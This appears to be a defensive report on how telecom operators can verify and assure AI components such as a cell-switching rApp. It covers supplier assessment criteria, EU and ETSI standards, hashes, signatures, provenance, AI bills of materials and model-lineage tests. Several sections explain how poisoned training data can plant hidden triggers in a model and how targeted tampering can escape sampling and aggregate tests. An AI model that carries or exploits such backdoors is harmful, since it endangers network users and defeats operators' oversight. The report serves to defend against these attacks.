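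AI can also help prove that code lacks certain kinds of flaw. A computer can check every step of such a proof, and the conclusion covers all inputs in a defined range, whereas a test covers only the inputs someone tried. For example, a proof can show that a program never crashes with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Such proofs used to take experts years. The one for seL4, an operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years. Language models can now write parts of these proofs, and because a computer checks each step, nobody has to trust the model that wrote it.

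A proof needs an exact statement of what the software must do. "Never write outside the reserved memory" is exact, but "never switch off a cell that people need" depends on terrain, storms and where people are. A proof could show that the rApp's code multiplies the model's weights correctly, but the same proof would hold if an attacker had tampered with the training data. Mathematicians can prove some narrow properties of trained models, such as a limit on how far a forecast moves when an input changes slightly, though this doesn't show that the forecast is right.

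Proofs could be more useful for the ordinary code that acts on the forecast. The supplier could add a rule that the rApp never switches off a cell on a protected list, whatever the model predicts, and prove that the code obeys it. The operator would still have to put the right cells on the list.

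## Which telecom supplier checks work on an AI model, and which need replacing?

The NCSC designed the Vendor Security Assessment (VSA) for products whose behaviour programmers specified in code. The usual checks therefore work on the code in the example rApp that acts on the forecast, but some have to change for the trained model that produces the forecast.

### Why reviewers can read code but not weights

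Suppose a programmer writes a rule that the rApp may switch a cell off if its forecast load is below 20% of capacity and its neighbours have room for the remaining phones. A reviewer can read the rule, ask why the limit is 20%, and notice if someone has added an exception for one town.

Nobody writes rules like this for the forecast, because the model learns its weights from past traffic. A reviewer can still read a very small model. If the forecast is 0.7 times the load at the same time last week plus 0.3 times the load now, a radio planner can judge whether that makes sense. But a neural network may have a million weights, and each one can affect the forecasts for every cell. A reviewer who opened the file would see a long list of numbers, none of them labelled with a particular town or a Friday evening.

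The operator should therefore find out what kind of model it is buying before deciding which checks to replace. Reviewers can check simple regressions and short decision trees almost as they would check code, so a small decision tree may be the better purchase if it forecasts nearly as well as a neural network. The NCSC's machine learning principles similarly advise developers to consider security as well as performance when choosing a model.

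### The VSA criteria applied to a model

The table covers the criteria in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's UK Code that a trained model affects most. It assumes that the rApp uses a neural network.

| VSA criterion | Original check | Does it work on the model? | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version control (V.A.3) | Pick a code change and trace who made it, why, and in which release | Yes, with more to record | Trace a model to its exact dataset, training code, settings and approver |
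| One global version (V.A.6) | Compare the product's fingerprint with the supplier's published list | Only if every customer gets the same model | List and test each customer's model separately |
| Third-party components (V.A.7) | Compare the component list with the product | For software libraries, but not for datasets | Inspect records of where each dataset and outside model came from |
| Code review (V.C.5) | Pick a change and see who reviewed it | No | Review changes to data and settings, then compare the old and new models' decisions |
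| Repeatable builds (V.C.6) | Rebuild a release and check that it works the same way | Partly | Retrain from saved records and compare decisions |
| Signing (V.E.1, V.E.2) | Check the signatures, then alter a file and see whether the product refuses to run it | Yes, if the signature covers the model file | Alter one weight and see whether the rApp refuses to load the model |
| Negative testing and fuzzing (V.G.4, V.G.5) | Send malformed messages and look for failures | Only for the software around the model | Send valid but misleading traffic reports and check the decisions |
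| Undocumented features (V.H.7) | Search the product for hidden administrator features | No | Test for known kinds of hidden behaviour and limit what the model can do |
| Vulnerability management (V.J) | Trace a flaw to its cause and to every affected product | Yes, but fixes are less predictable | Trace bad data to every model trained on it, then retest the retrained models |

Most of the other criteria, such as those on administrator access and business continuity, need little or no change. For example, the VSA covers whether a supplier could replace key staff, and for the rApp those staff should include the data scientists who know how to retrain the model.

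### Checks that need a wider scope

Signature checks work on an AI model almost unchanged. A digital signature lets the rApp check that a file came from the supplier and that nobody has altered it since. But the VSA's lab test covers "executable code (binaries, scripts, etc)", and a model file is usually data. A supplier could sign all its programs, leave the model's weights unsigned, and still pass if the tester followed the wording literally. The operator should ask the supplier to sign the model file, the switching threshold and any list of protected cells as well.

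For version control, the VSA calls for a log of every code change, including who made it and why. A supplier can meet that expectation and still keep its training data in a shared folder that anyone on the data science team can edit. For a model, the log also needs to cover the data and training settings, and include a hash of each dataset so that later changes can be detected.

The criterion on global versions is harder to adapt. Under the VSA, a single version for all customers is preferable because a supplier is unlikely to support dozens of variants properly. But a model trained on one operator's traffic may make better forecasts for that operator's cells than a global model would. A supplier that retrains a separate model for each of 30 customers four times a year produces 120 models a year, too many to test by hand.

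Criterion V.A.5 of the VSA suggests a compromise, since it lets suppliers deliver customer-specific functions as optional modules. The rApp's supplier could keep the program code the same for everyone and treat each customer's model as a separate module with its own version number. Operators could then share evidence about the code and each test their own model.

The operator can check third-party components by scanning the delivered package and comparing its software libraries with the supplier's list. No equivalent scan can list the datasets used to train a model's weights. A dataset also has no supported version in the usual sense, since its publisher rarely issues security fixes for it. The operator has to rely on records the supplier made when it obtained the data, which is a good reason to ask for them in a spot check as well as in a questionnaire.

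Code review needs replacing. A colleague can read the ten lines a programmer changed, but retraining changes almost every weight in a neural network, and comparing the old and new files reveals nothing useful. A colleague can instead review the decisions people made that led to the new weights. If the supplier added three months of traffic records from a new customer to the training data, the reviewer can ask who provided the records, whether they contain odd gaps, and why the supplier needed them.

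The reviewer can then run the old and new models on the same traffic and list the cells they treat most differently. If a cell that used to stay on every evening now switches off at six, the supplier should be able to explain why. This comparison won't catch every problem, but it lets a radio planner focus on a few dozen cells out of 10,000.

### Why retraining rarely gives the same weights

The inspectors who reviewed Huawei's software tried to rebuild it from source code to check that they had read the right code. This kind of check is unreliable for a neural network. If an operator retrains the model from the supplier's data, the resulting file will usually differ from the supplier's, even if the supplier has been honest.

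Training normally starts from random weights. The training program feeds in small batches of data, often in random order, and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to reduce the forecasting error. It may do this many thousands of times. Different starting weights lead to different final weights, and many combinations forecast about equally well. Two units in the network can swap roles, which changes the weights but not the forecasts.

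The supplier can remove this randomness by saving the seed, the number from which the computer generates its random choices. Rounding is harder to control. Computers store most fractions only approximately, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the result. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors split long sums among thousands of small units, which may combine their results in a different order each time. The first difference is tiny, but every later adjustment builds on it.

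Training software often has settings that fix the order of these operations, which usually slows training. These settings normally guarantee the same result only on the same hardware with the same software versions. Exact reproduction can be impractical for a large language model trained on thousands of processors. A model that forecasts cell load is much smaller, and its supplier may well be able to reproduce it exactly on one ordinary processor. The operator should ask for an exact match first and accept something weaker only if the supplier can explain why an exact match isn't possible.

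The weaker test is to compare the models' behaviour. V.C.6 already allows this, because it requires functional equivalence and an explanation of each remaining difference. For ordinary software, the explanation might be that each build contains the time it was made. Nobody can explain a million differences between models' weights one by one, so the operator has to decide in advance how much the models' decisions may differ.

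For example, the supplier could retrain the model five times from its saved records. The operator then runs the five copies on a day of traffic it has chosen and finds that any two disagree on about 0.2% of the 960,000 decisions. If the delivered model also disagrees with each copy on about 0.2%, the records plausibly describe how the supplier made it. If it disagrees on 2%, the supplier probably used different data or settings and should explain the discrepancy.

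This test can easily miss tampering that affects only a few cells. The ordinary disagreement of 0.2% is 1,920 decisions a day, while the model makes only 96 decisions a day about each cell. Someone could change every decision about the only cell covering a valley without noticeably affecting the total, so the operator should also compare the models cell by cell. If an attacker altered the training data before the supplier saved it, all five copies learned from the altered data, so their agreement is no evidence that the data is trustworthy.

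### Why there is no simple search for hidden behaviour

The VSA tells testers to search released products for undocumented administrator accounts and features. This can be difficult, but a hidden account in ordinary software must leave evidence in the program: a stored password or key, an instruction that checks it, and a path to the functions it unlocks. Testers can scan for strings that look like passwords, and specialists can read the machine instructions.

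A model can have hidden behaviour without any of these. Suppose someone altered the training data so that the rApp forecasts almost no traffic whenever a cell's load follows an unusual sequence over several hours. That sequence appears nowhere in the program's code. The model learned this response the same way it learned everything else, and the weights that produce it may also contribute to normal forecasts.

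Testers also have no list of documented behaviour to compare with the model. With ordinary software, they can look for functions that the manual leaves out. A manual for the rApp might explain that the model forecasts load, but it can't list the forecast for every possible input.

Trying every input isn't feasible either. Suppose the model reads the load every 15 minutes for the past day, and each of the 96 readings is a whole percentage from 0 to 100. There are then more than 10^192 possible inputs, and a computer testing a billion a second for a century would get through only about 3 × 10^18. Real traffic makes up a tiny part of the possible inputs, and an attacker would choose a trigger that it is unlikely to produce by accident.

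Specialised tests can find some kinds of trigger, but a clean result doesn't show that a model has none. The conventional search is still worth doing on the code around the model and on the model file itself, because some file formats can carry code that runs when software opens it.

The operator can't rule out hidden behaviour, so it also needs to limit the damage. An account with few privileges and a list of protected cells both help, whatever triggers the behaviour. This makes the VSA's criterion on least privilege, V.D.6, more important for a model than for ordinary software.

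### Testing and repairing a model

Fuzzing, or testing with malformed data, mainly checks the code that reads the traffic reports. If a report gives a cell's load as minus 5%, or as a word, the rApp should reject it. A neural network itself seldom crashes, because it turns almost any set of numbers into a forecast.

The more dangerous inputs for the model are reports that are correctly formatted but wrong or unusual. A tester could report loads of 3% in 12 neighbouring cells at six o'clock on a working day and see whether the rApp switches off all 12. Somebody has to decide beforehand what the rApp should do, and the operator's radio planners are the obvious people. ETSI's *Harmonized Documentation Guidelines for Trustworthy AI Systems* (2026) includes robustness to noise and to adversarial inputs (those designed to mislead a model) among the properties to test in machine learning systems.

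Under V.G.5, the customer should also ask how much of the code the fuzzing reached. This is a useful measure for ordinary software, because code that no test has run may contain a flaw. In a typical neural network, a single forecast runs nearly all of the model's code, because the program performs the same multiplications for every input. A supplier could therefore claim nearly 100% coverage after testing one traffic report. The customer would learn more by asking which situations the tests included, such as storms, power cuts and large events.

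The VSA's approach to vulnerabilities adapts well to AI models. In one spot check, the operator names a vulnerable software component and asks the supplier for every product that contains it. For the rApp, the operator could name a dataset and ask for every model the supplier trained on it. A supplier that can't answer within a day or two would struggle to respond if the data turned out to be poisoned.

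Repairs to an AI model are less predictable than repairs to ordinary software, where a programmer can often fix a flaw by changing a few lines. Retraining on corrected data can alter forecasts everywhere, so a repair that keeps the valley's cell on might switch one off in a coastal town. The supplier should keep a record of past failures and test each new model on all of them. In an emergency, it may be safer to add the affected cell to the protected list and retrain later.

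An operator can also go back to an earlier model. The VSA expects an alert when someone installs an older version, because old code often has publicly known flaws. But an older model may be safer than the current one, so the operator should keep the alert and make sure its engineers can still restore the last model that passed its tests.

### What ETSI's AI standard adds

ETSI, a European standards body that works mainly on telecoms, has published a standard that covers some of these gaps. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), known as EN 304 223, sets out 13 principles:

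| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of AI threats<br>2. Design for security as well as functionality and performance<br>3. Evaluate threats and manage risks<br>4. Enable human responsibility |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets<br>6. Secure the infrastructure<br>7. Secure the supply chain<br>8. Document data, models and prompts<br>9. Test and evaluate |
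| Deployment | 10. Communicate with users and others affected |
| Maintenance | 11. Provide updates and patches<br>12. Monitor the system's behaviour |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly |

The standard isn't legally binding by itself. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw conflicting standards, but companies can choose whether to follow it. An operator can make it binding on a supplier by putting it in the contract.

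Each principle applies to particular roles. The rApp's supplier is a Developer. The operator is a System Operator, the standard's term for a company that deploys or maintains an AI system. The operator is probably also a Data Custodian, the role of whoever controls the traffic records. If the operator's own engineers retrained the model, the operator would also become a Developer.

The standard requires both the supplier and the operator to rerun evaluations on released models they intend to use. This goes further than the UK Code, which lets an operator rely on someone else's test under certain conditions. An operator that uses a poorly documented model must justify the decision in writing, assess the risk and add controls to reduce it. A lack of other available suppliers can be an acceptable reason.

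The supplier has to keep an audit trail and publish fingerprints of any model components it shares. If it trained the model on public data, it has to record where and how it obtained the data. It should also record the date, so that it can tell whether a poisoning attack reported later affected its copy. The fingerprint rule wouldn't help much with a hosted rApp, because the supplier never hands over the model.

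The supplier has to test a model before releasing it, and the operator has to test it before deploying it, with the supplier's support. Both should use independent testers with relevant skills. The supplier should treat a major update as a new version and test it again, but the standard doesn't define "major", so the rApp's supplier could call each retraining minor and skip the new tests.

Like the UK Code, the standard distinguishes requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"). It requires the supplier to keep the audit trail and test the model, but only recommends giving operators the documentation and sharing the test findings. A supplier could therefore meet every requirement and leave the operator with little evidence. An operator that uses the standard in a contract should make these recommendations mandatory and specify that every retrained model counts as a major update.

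EN 304 223 also covers models that keep learning after delivery only briefly, but the NCSC's machine learning principles treat continual learning as a separate risk. If the rApp adjusted its weights every night using the operator's latest traffic, the laboratory's results would start to go out of date after the first update. An attacker who could send false traffic reports could also gradually retrain the model without access to the supplier's systems. The operator could ask the supplier to switch off continual learning, or to hold back each night's version until it passes a fixed set of tests.

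### Who checks that a supplier follows the standard

A supplier can declare that it conforms to EN 304 223 because the standard doesn't require an outside assessor. This declaration has the same weakness as any other security declaration, but it gives the operator a precise list of promises to check.

ETSI's planned companion document on how to assess conformity, TS 104 216, was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. An operator that receives a certificate or declaration for EN 304 223 should therefore ask who the assessor was, which assessment method they used, and which model version they examined.

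ETSI has also published TS 104 008, a method for continuous assessment in which software repeats the checks automatically as the system changes. In its announcement, ETSI (2026) argues that one-off audits are no longer sufficient for systems that change through retraining and updates. Continuous assessment would suit the rApp, whose supplier could run the same tests on every new model and send the operator the results. But if the supplier chooses the tests, the data and the pass marks, automation only produces the supplier's own evidence more often. The operator should contribute some of the tests and keep them secret from the people who train the model.

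An operator shouldn't accept conformity with EN 304 223 as proof that a supplier meets the requirements of the EU's AI Act. *AI Security Standards* (Cadzow, 2025) explains that the European Commission had not invited ETSI to write the standards requested under the Act. Cadzow, who chairs the ETSI committee behind EN 304 223, still considered the committee's work relevant to the Act, and ETSI's *A world first* (2026) presents the standard as support for the Act's cybersecurity provisions. Conformity may well be useful preparation for meeting the Act's requirements.

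### What EU law requires suppliers to prove

The EU's AI Act places its main security duties on suppliers of "high-risk" AI systems. These include safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, which covers public telecom networks. The rApp's status depends on whether software that saves electricity can be a safety component.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the definition in July 2026. A component now qualifies if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure endangers them. Software used only for performance optimisation, efficiency or automation generally doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

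In draft guidance from May 2026, the European Commission gives AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as an example of AI with a direct safety function. It sees no such function in AI that optimises a network or predicts its load, so the rApp's supplier could reasonably conclude that the rApp isn't high-risk.

There is also a decent argument that the rApp is safety-related. If it switches off the only cell covering a valley, someone there may be unable to call an ambulance. The same draft classes a traffic control system as safety-related partly because a malfunction could obstruct emergency services. But the draft excludes software that forecasts electricity demand because other systems handle the core safety functions. By that reasoning, the rApp's supplier would have a stronger case for exclusion if separate code that the model couldn't override kept essential cells on.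 The draft predates the July amendment, and the Commission planned to adopt the final guidance by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy (2026).

If the rApp is high-risk, its supplier will have to show that it manages the system's risks, controls the quality of its training data, keeps technical documentation and logs, and allows human oversight. It will also have to show that the system is accurate and can withstand errors and attacks, including poisoned training data. This is close to what the operator wants to know, but the supplier can assess its own compliance, because of the high-risk uses the Act lists, only certain biometric systems may need an outside assessor. The operator is entitled to instructions that include the system's accuracy and known limitations, but the full technical documentation is for regulators.

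None of these high-risk duties applies yet. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the amending law came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for critical infrastructure until 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. It is unclear whether retraining a model without changing its structure or purpose would count as a significant change. If it doesn't, an rApp that first went on sale in 2026 could remain exempt through years of retraining.

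AI built into a base station could also count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs outside assessment under EU product law. Those rules start on 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council excluded products that need such an assessment only because of risks like radio interference, so most energy-saving features in radios probably won't count as high-risk on this basis either.

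The Cyber Resilience Act will affect far more telecom software, because it covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU, whether or not they contain AI. Suppliers have to assess their products' security risks, deliver them without known exploitable vulnerabilities, protect programs and data against unauthorised changes, and provide security updates. They also have to keep a list of software components, but they don't have to give it to customers. Under the timetable in the 2024 Act, suppliers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and the main product requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

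Self-assessment is enough for most products under this Act as well. The Act is stricter about products it lists as "important", including network management systems. Their suppliers need an outside body to assess the product unless they follow recognised European standards or specifications, or have a suitable European certificate. The rApp's control platform probably belongs in this group, and the rApp might too, since it changes the settings of base stations. A purely hosted service may fall outside the Act.

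A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements also legally counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the supplier's declaration covers them. An operator that receives such a declaration should look for the parts about the model, because a supplier could write at length about encryption and access control but very little about poisoned data.

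British operators buying for British networks generally can't rely on either Act. But a supplier that also sells in the EU will have to prepare the documents anyway, so a British operator can ask for copies with little extra work for the supplier.

### India's ratings for fairness and robustness

India has instead been developing ratings for particular properties of AI systems. By mid-2024, the Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), the technical arm of India's telecom department, had released a standard for assessing and rating fairness and was developing another for robustness, according to BharatNet's *DoT Says, India Leading the Way in Drafting Global Standards* (2024). An operator that wants a robustness rating should ask TEC whether that standard is finished.

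Under the voluntary fairness standard, the assessor considers where bias could arise, sets limits for the chosen measures, and tests the system against those limits. For the rApp, a sensible measure would be how often it wrongly switches off cells in different kinds of area. If the rate is 0.02% in rural areas and 0.005% in cities, rural customers face four times as many errors per decision, which an average for the whole network could hide. The test could also reveal tampering aimed at one region, though that isn't its purpose.

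A robustness rating would be more relevant to security. For instance, testers could delete 5% of the traffic reports, add errors to the rest, and measure how many more cells the rApp wrongly switches off. Random errors are easier to withstand than ones an attacker has chosen, so the operator would need to know which kind the testers used. The operator would also need a new rating after each retraining, because retraining may make the model worse at coping with missing data.

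## How can an operator verify which model it received and where it came from?

An operator can easily check whether the rApp's supplier delivered the same model that a laboratory tested. Checking what the supplier made that model from is much harder, because most of the evidence is in the supplier's own records.

### From training data to the network

The supplier collects traffic records from other operators, adds public weather data and trains the forecasting model. It then converts the model to a format that runs quickly, packages it with the program code and settings, and puts the package on a download server. The operator installs the package on its control platform, and the rApp loads the model into memory.

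Suppose version 4.3 also includes an assistant, a small language model that explains to engineers why the rApp switched a cell off. The supplier probably adapted it from an existing model, known as the base model.

| Step | What could go wrong | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Someone alters the traffic records | Compare hashes with the operators that provided them |
| Choosing a base model | The supplier uses a model it doesn't disclose | Lineage test |
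| Training | A developer uses different data or settings | Build provenance, retraining |
| Packaging | The supplier includes the wrong model or settings | Compare hashes with the laboratory's report |
| Delivery | An attacker replaces a file | Signature |
| Running | The rApp loads another model from the internet | Attestation, limits on network access |

Telecom buyers have had little guidance on these checks. Katsis and colleagues criticise earlier surveys of open radio networks for leaving out reproducible builds, benchmark datasets and training records as ways to verify opaque models.

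### Hashes

An operator can ask a laboratory to record a model file's cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. The common SHA-256 method produces 64 characters for a file of any size. Changing a single weight changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. So if the laboratory's hash matches the operator's, the two have the same file.

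The operator should get the hash directly from the laboratory. An attacker who can replace the model on a download server can probably also replace a hash published beside it.

The hashes, like the supplier's signature, should cover the settings as well as the model. The rApp might multiply each load by a number in a settings file before passing it to the model. Someone who halved that number would make every cell look half as busy without changing the model file.

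Harmless changes also break the match. Thakur and Khoury (2026) point out in *Training Leaves Traces* that a hash is useless for recognising a model after any change to its weights. If the supplier compresses the model after the laboratory has tested it, for example by storing each weight with fewer digits, the operator can't tell from the hashes whether it has a compressed copy or an unrelated model. The simplest solution is for the laboratory to test the compressed file. If the supplier encrypts each customer's copy, the operator has to compare the hash of the decrypted file, which the platform could compute when it loads the model.

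### Signatures

To sign a file, the supplier combines the file's hash with a private key, and the operator uses the matching public key to check the result. A successful check shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this file.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has developed a method for signing models. A model often consists of several files, so the software hashes each one, lists the hashes and signs the list. Verification then fails if a file has changed or is missing. The supplier can use its own long-term key or a service called Sigstore, which gives a signer a certificate that is valid for a few minutes and records the signature in a public log. A supplier that watches the log can notice if somebody else signs a model in its name.

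A valid signature doesn't show that a model is safe. If the supplier trains a model on traffic records that an attacker has altered, then signs it, the signature guarantees only that the operator receives the poisoned model as the supplier made it. Anyone who steals the private key can also produce valid signatures, and an old, faulty model still has a valid signature after the supplier has replaced it. The operator therefore also has to check the version number and decide separately whether the model behaves acceptably.

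### Build provenance and dataset records

Provenance is a verifiable record of who made something, from what and by which process. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a widely used framework for it. Under SLSA, the system that builds the software records the hash of the finished file, the instructions it followed and the inputs it knows about.

SLSA's build level 1 requires only that the record exist. Level 2 requires a hosted build system to sign it. Level 3 also requires that system to isolate each build and keep the signing key away from the people who write the build instructions. If the rApp's supplier applied level 3 to training, a data scientist would find it very hard to train a model on a laptop and pass it off as the official one.

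SLSA was designed for ordinary software and fits AI training imperfectly. Even level 3 requires only a best-effort list of inputs, so the list may omit a base model that the training program downloads partway through. A supplier that runs its own build system could also forge the whole provenance record. Provenance therefore protects an operator better against an intruder or a careless employee than against a dishonest supplier.

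Researchers are trying to reduce this dependence on the supplier. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) describes AIBoMGen, a system that records and signs the datasets and settings during training. Another system, AICert, uses hardware to tie the finished model to its training settings and dataset hashes. Neither can show that the data were accurate.

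The supplier should record the source and date of every dataset, any changes made to it, and a hash. EN 304 223 already expects the source and date for public data. In a spot check, the operator can hash the supplier's stored copy and compare the result with the training record. A match shows that the copy hasn't changed since the supplier recorded the hash, but an attacker may have altered the data before then.

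If the operators that provided the traffic records kept a hash of each file they sent, comparing hashes would reveal any later alteration. Comparing a random sample of records is much less reliable. If an attacker altered one record in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 would include an altered record about 63% of the time. But if the attacker altered only the records from four hours each Friday evening for one cell out of 10,000, that would be one record in 420,000, and the same sample would include an altered record only 0.24% of the time.

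### A bill of materials for the rApp

An AI bill of materials records these details in a machine-readable file. The two main formats are CycloneDX, from the security non-profit OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. CycloneDX has covered machine learning models since 2023, and SPDX added sections for AI and datasets in 2024. Both have fields for hashes, datasets and parent models, but a supplier can leave many of them empty.

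A shortened list for version 4.3 might look like this:

| Entry | Supplier's information | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting model | SHA-256 3f9a…c21e | **Verify:** hash the delivered file |
| Settings | Switch off below 20% load, SHA-256 b704…19de | **Verify:** hash and read the file |
| Software libraries | 43 names and versions | **Verify:** scan the package |
| Forecasting error | 3.1 percentage points on average | **Sample:** repeat the test on chosen nights |
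| Traffic records | Two operators, January 2024 to June 2026, SHA-256 81d0…77ac | **Sample:** inspect the stored copy and contact one of the operators |
| Training run | Run 212, July 2026, signed record | **Sample:** pick the run and ask the supplier to repeat it |
| Assistant's base model | None, trained in-house | **Trust**, unless a lineage test finds a match |
| Completeness | No other data or models used | **Trust** |

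The last row, which says the list is complete, is the hardest to verify. The operator can disprove it by finding something the supplier left out, but can't prove it even by checking every listed entry. CycloneDX lets a supplier mark a list as complete, but that mark is also only the supplier's claim.

The same problem explains how a list can look complete but omit a base model. The supplier could list the assistant as its own product, with the right name, version and hash, and leave the parent field empty. A format checker would find nothing wrong. The supplier may not be lying, because it could have bought the model from a company that had already renamed it.

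### How complete AI bills of materials are in practice

Erfan and colleagues started with 2.9 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. They selected the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads, then used an OWASP tool to turn each model's public information into a CycloneDX file. The tool scores completeness out of 100.

The average was 54.3 and the best was 68.7. Every file had all the required fields, but those only identify the document itself, for instance by its format and serial number. 39% named any datasets and 17% gave technical limitations. Nearly all had a description, but only 211 (0.2%) had a meaningful one rather than placeholder text.

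The tool may have caused some of the gaps. Seven fields, including intended use, were empty in all 97,940 files, and it seems unlikely that no developer had published that information. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the tool extracts information may have affected which fields appeared. A commercial supplier writing its own list for a paying customer could also produce a much more complete one.

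The study measured whether developers had provided information, not whether it was true. An operator can conclude from it only that a bill of materials that passes a format check may still contain almost nothing useful about the model. To find out whether the entries are correct, the operator has to check some of them.

Information about parent models is particularly patchy. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that Hugging Face doesn't require developers to name a base model and doesn't verify the name if they do. It cites an earlier study that found no documented parent for more than 60% of the models on the site. Some of those models were trained from scratch and have no parent, so the figure overstates how many have an undocumented one.

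### Undisclosed base models

In March 2026, the coding company Cursor launched its Composer 2 model without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to VentureBeat, a user found out within hours by routing Cursor's network traffic through a program on his own computer. The requests showed an internal model name that included "kimi-k2p5". Cursor confirmed the connection, and a co-founder called the omission a mistake. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the starting point.

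Moonshot said that Cursor had used the model through an authorised commercial partnership, so the problem was that Cursor hadn't disclosed it. Customers learned about the base model only because of an oversight. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception in its previous version, and soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well. A telecom operator should monitor which outside servers an AI component contacts, but it can't rely on finding a name that reveals the base model.

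An undisclosed base model matters even if the supplier has done nothing illegal. If researchers find a flaw in the base model, the operator won't know that its own product may share it. The operator also can't assess the company that trained the base model, or test the original to see what the supplier's extra training changed.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party studied the wider use of Chinese open-weight models by American companies. Their Republican chairs published the results in November 2026. They warn that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing its origin. They also argue that Chinese models can behave differently in ways ordinary evaluations may miss.

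The chairs compare these models to Huawei and ZTE equipment. Small and rural American carriers kept buying that equipment after a 2012 warning because it was affordable and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. A model is easier to remove than a radio on a mast, but harder to find. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists an AI bill of materials and a ban on Chinese models in sensitive critical infrastructure functions among the report's 12 recommendations. If Congress adopted that ban, an American carrier would need to know the origin of every model that controls its network.

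Companies choose Chinese models for ordinary business reasons. The House Homeland Security Committee found that they were cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems, and that no American open-weight model matched them on price and performance. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) cites the committee's findings that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and that DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families. Neither company paid the developers, so an auditor who looked only at invoices could miss the models. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model in a larger system could take six months.

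Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States, which the committees agreed greatly reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. Hosting a model there doesn't remove hidden behaviour from its weights. A Chinese origin isn't evidence that a model has hidden behaviour, though, and an American model could have a backdoor too. An operator can test open weights in its own laboratory, so a rule based only on country of origin might lead it to choose a closed service that it can't inspect.

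### Testing whether one model derives from another

Further training usually leaves traces of the base model in the weights. Lineage tests check for these traces, so they can work when the supplier has renamed the model and its hash has changed.

Thakur and Khoury's test uses networks made of blocks, each of which adds a correction to the numbers passing through it. In a simple block, two tables of weights, W_in and W_out, produce the correction. The test multiplies the tables to get M = W_out W_in, then removes a pattern that trained models of this kind tend to share:

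R = M − (tr(M) / d) I

Here tr(M) is the sum of M's diagonal entries, d is the number of rows, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The test compares R for matching blocks in two models and averages the results. Related models score close to 1 and unrelated ones close to 0. Someone could try to disguise a model by swapping units inside a block, which changes both tables but not the forecasts. The score stays the same because the swaps cancel when the test multiplies the tables.

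Thakur and Khoury tried the test on 52 pairs of small networks and 45 pairs of small language models, and it separated related from unrelated pairs perfectly. It also correctly identified which three of ten public models derived from LLaMA-2. But the test requires both models to have the same number and width of layers, and it can't show which came first.

Bin Adil and Aamir built modelDNA, a tool that compares samples of a model's weights with 37 known base models. They tested it on models whose publishers had documented the parent model. It found the right parent in all 13 scored cases and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. But a tool that missed 20% of derived models would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 13 right.

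The tool can also miss that one model was derived from another. It found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had expanded an existing model from 32 layers to 48. Bin Adil and Aamir expected this and left the model out of the score, but an operator that took "no match" as proof of independent training would have been wrong. One of the tool's four measures compares weights directly, and *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that weight similarity can drop noticeably after extensive further training. This could be a problem for products like Composer 2, because Cursor said its own training accounted for three-quarters of the computing.

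No test of weights can detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate another model's answers. The new model inherits the other model's behaviour but none of its weights. A determined supplier can also defeat some tests by disguising the weights.

A match can still be hard to interpret. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro model and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, and Huawei denied any derivation. Bin Adil and Aamir note that the number meant little to readers until those readers saw that unrelated models typically scored about 0.3 to 0.7. An operator should ask how unrelated models score on the same test before accusing a supplier.

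If the rApp's assistant clearly matched a public model, the operator would have good reason to reject the supplier's "trained in-house" entry, whereas finding no match would only slightly support it. Lineage tests are less useful for the forecasting model because they mainly compare language models. To check that model, the operator would need the weights of the specific model it suspected the supplier had copied.

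### Attestation of the running model

A correct file on disk doesn't prove that the rApp is using it. In hardware attestation, a processor with a built-in secret key measures the software it loads, usually by hashing it, and signs the result. The operator first sends a random number, which the processor includes in its reply so that nobody can reuse an old reply. The operator then checks the signature against the chip manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurements with the expected hashes.

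The attestation reply shows what a genuine processor loaded, as long as the system measures the model as well as the program code. If it measures only the code, the rApp could load a different model and still pass. Attestation also can't detect false traffic reports, and the operator has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

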